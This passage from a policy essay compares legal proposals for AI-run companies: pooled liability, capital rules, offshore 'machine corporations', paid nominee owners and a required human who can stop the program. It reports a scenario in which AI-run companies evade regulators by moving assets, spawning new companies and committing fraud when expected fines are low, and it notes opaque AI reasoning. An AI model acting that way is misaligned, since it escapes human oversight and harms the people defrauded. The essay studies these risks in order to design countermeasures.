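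Larger capital requirements might not solve this. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year's losses with 99.5 percent probability, which covers disasters up to roughly a once-in-200-years event. A shared fault with a one-in-500 chance each year could fall outside that limit. A developer that made the fault even rarer might then still need the same amount of capital, so the rule would not reward it for the improvement.

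Zucca would combine the liability of companies under common control, make developers pay for harm caused by defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to cover it. Nora's 20 companies would then count as one when the hospital sued. The rules for developers are harder to apply to open-weight models, because a company that gives its model away cannot monitor the users or charge them for the risk.

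To combine companies' liability, a court also has to know which ones are under common control. A registry of A-corps would show that Nora owned all 20. If 20 memberless companies followed copies of the same program, the court would first have to decide whether sharing a program counts as common control.

### Companies that cannot go to prison

Hoel and Aguirre imagine the same tactic on a larger scale, used by companies that only AI runs, which they call "machine corporations", or M-corps. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) describes their scenario, in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them.

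A human who breaks the law for a company may go to prison, but an M-corp faces at worst a fine or dissolution. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives this as a reason to tie every AI system's actions to a legal person with humans behind it. Suppose a fraud would earn $100,000, the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, and the fine is $300,000. The expected fine is only $60,000, so the fraud is worth committing for an M-corp that seeks only profit. A human manager would also face a 20 percent chance of prosecution, which could be enough to deter them.

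Regulators could raise the fine to $900,000, which would make the expected fine $180,000 and the fraud unprofitable on average. But this works only if the company has $900,000 when it is fined. An M-corp that has already moved its money can ignore even the larger fine. The threat of prison matters most for companies like this, and less for a well-funded company with a lot to lose.

Prosecutors would also have trouble proving intent, which for a company usually depends on what its employees were thinking. An M-corp's reasoning might fill millions or even billions of documents, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find hard to read. Delaware's draft would make intent easier to prove by presuming that an AI agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

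Hoel and Aguirre want every company that is formed or operates in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. According to Markovic, their other proposals are:

- a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, much as a licence plate links a car to its owner
- a ban on AI reasoning that people cannot read
- more liability for developers whose opaque agents cause harm
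- new international anti-money-laundering standards that would keep M-corps out of banks

Hoel and Aguirre have not settled how far one jurisdiction may restrict companies formed in another. The Marshall Islands, for example, could ignore their rule. The bank standard is probably their best answer, since M-corps that sell to Americans will eventually want dollars. The ban on unreadable reasoning seems less certain to help, because a readable explanation may still leave out what led to a decision.

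### Paying someone to be responsible

They also have no solution yet for people who take money to act as the accountable human. Owen, the nominee who follows Pinebox's program for $500 a month, would satisfy a rule that required only a name. If he risked prison, he might charge $5,000, but somebody desperate enough would probably still take the job.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that Argentina's bill would put the promoter's own money at risk. But a founder could hire a promoter who has no money.

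A law that requires a human to have real control is harder to evade than one that requires only a name. An official could test Owen's control by asking him to suspend Pinebox's payments for an hour. If he could do that, he could also stop the program for good, so a founder who wanted to protect it would hesitate to use him.

British financial regulation shows that such a system can work, but it requires careful vetting. Since 2016, a bank's senior managers have needed a regulator's approval, and regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. This much vetting makes sense for a bank but would be excessive for a kayak rental company. A legislature could reserve it for AI-run companies in dangerous industries or above a certain size.

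None of this ensures that a real owner pays attention. Arbel and colleagues argue that punishing a human who could not have prevented the harm is unfair and deters nobody. Their argument is sound for a single bad decision among thousands, but weaker if customers had complained for a month and the owner never opened the emails. A sensible law would therefore make the human responsible for a few things a human can do, such as keeping the company funded, answering officials and stopping the program after a clear warning.

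### Who would own, decide and profit?

| Proposal | Who holds title? | Who has the final say? | Who benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayern's memberless LLC | The company | The program, within the operating agreement | The company, or anyone the agreement names |
| Gervais and Nay's AI inside a company | The company | Possibly the AI alone | The company's members, if it has any |
| Salib and Goldstein's economic rights | The AI system | The AI system, over its own property | The AI system and those it trades with |
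| The A-corp | The company | The AI from day to day, though its human owner can take the profits and close it | The human owner, who might give the AI an allowance |
| Brensing's two levels | The operating company | Humans, through the holding company | The holding company's owners |
| Hoel and Aguirre's rule | The company | At least one identifiable human | Whoever owns the company |

Only Salib and Goldstein's proposal gives an AI property of its own, so it gives the AI the most to lose but is also the hardest to reverse if it turns out badly. The A-corp is easier to reverse, but the AI has a stake in it only if the owner chooses to share the profits.

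Hoel and Aguirre's rule is about control, and a person can control a company without owning it or profiting from it, as a charity's directors do. The fund for mathematical proofs could therefore comply even without an owner, by appointing someone who can suspend payments. Complying would be much harder for the thousands of M-corps, since each would need a person with the power to shut it down.

The case for requiring a human who can stop the company is strong, because this costs an honest business little and gives the authorities somebody who can act quickly. The case for requiring a human owner is weaker. An owner has more reason to watch the company than a hired supervisor does, but limited liability protects the owner's other assets, and Zucca's example shows how cheaply an owner can reduce the amount at stake in the company. To a hospital that has lost its records, whether the law treats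 Nora's 20 companies as one will matter more than whether it requires a human owner.
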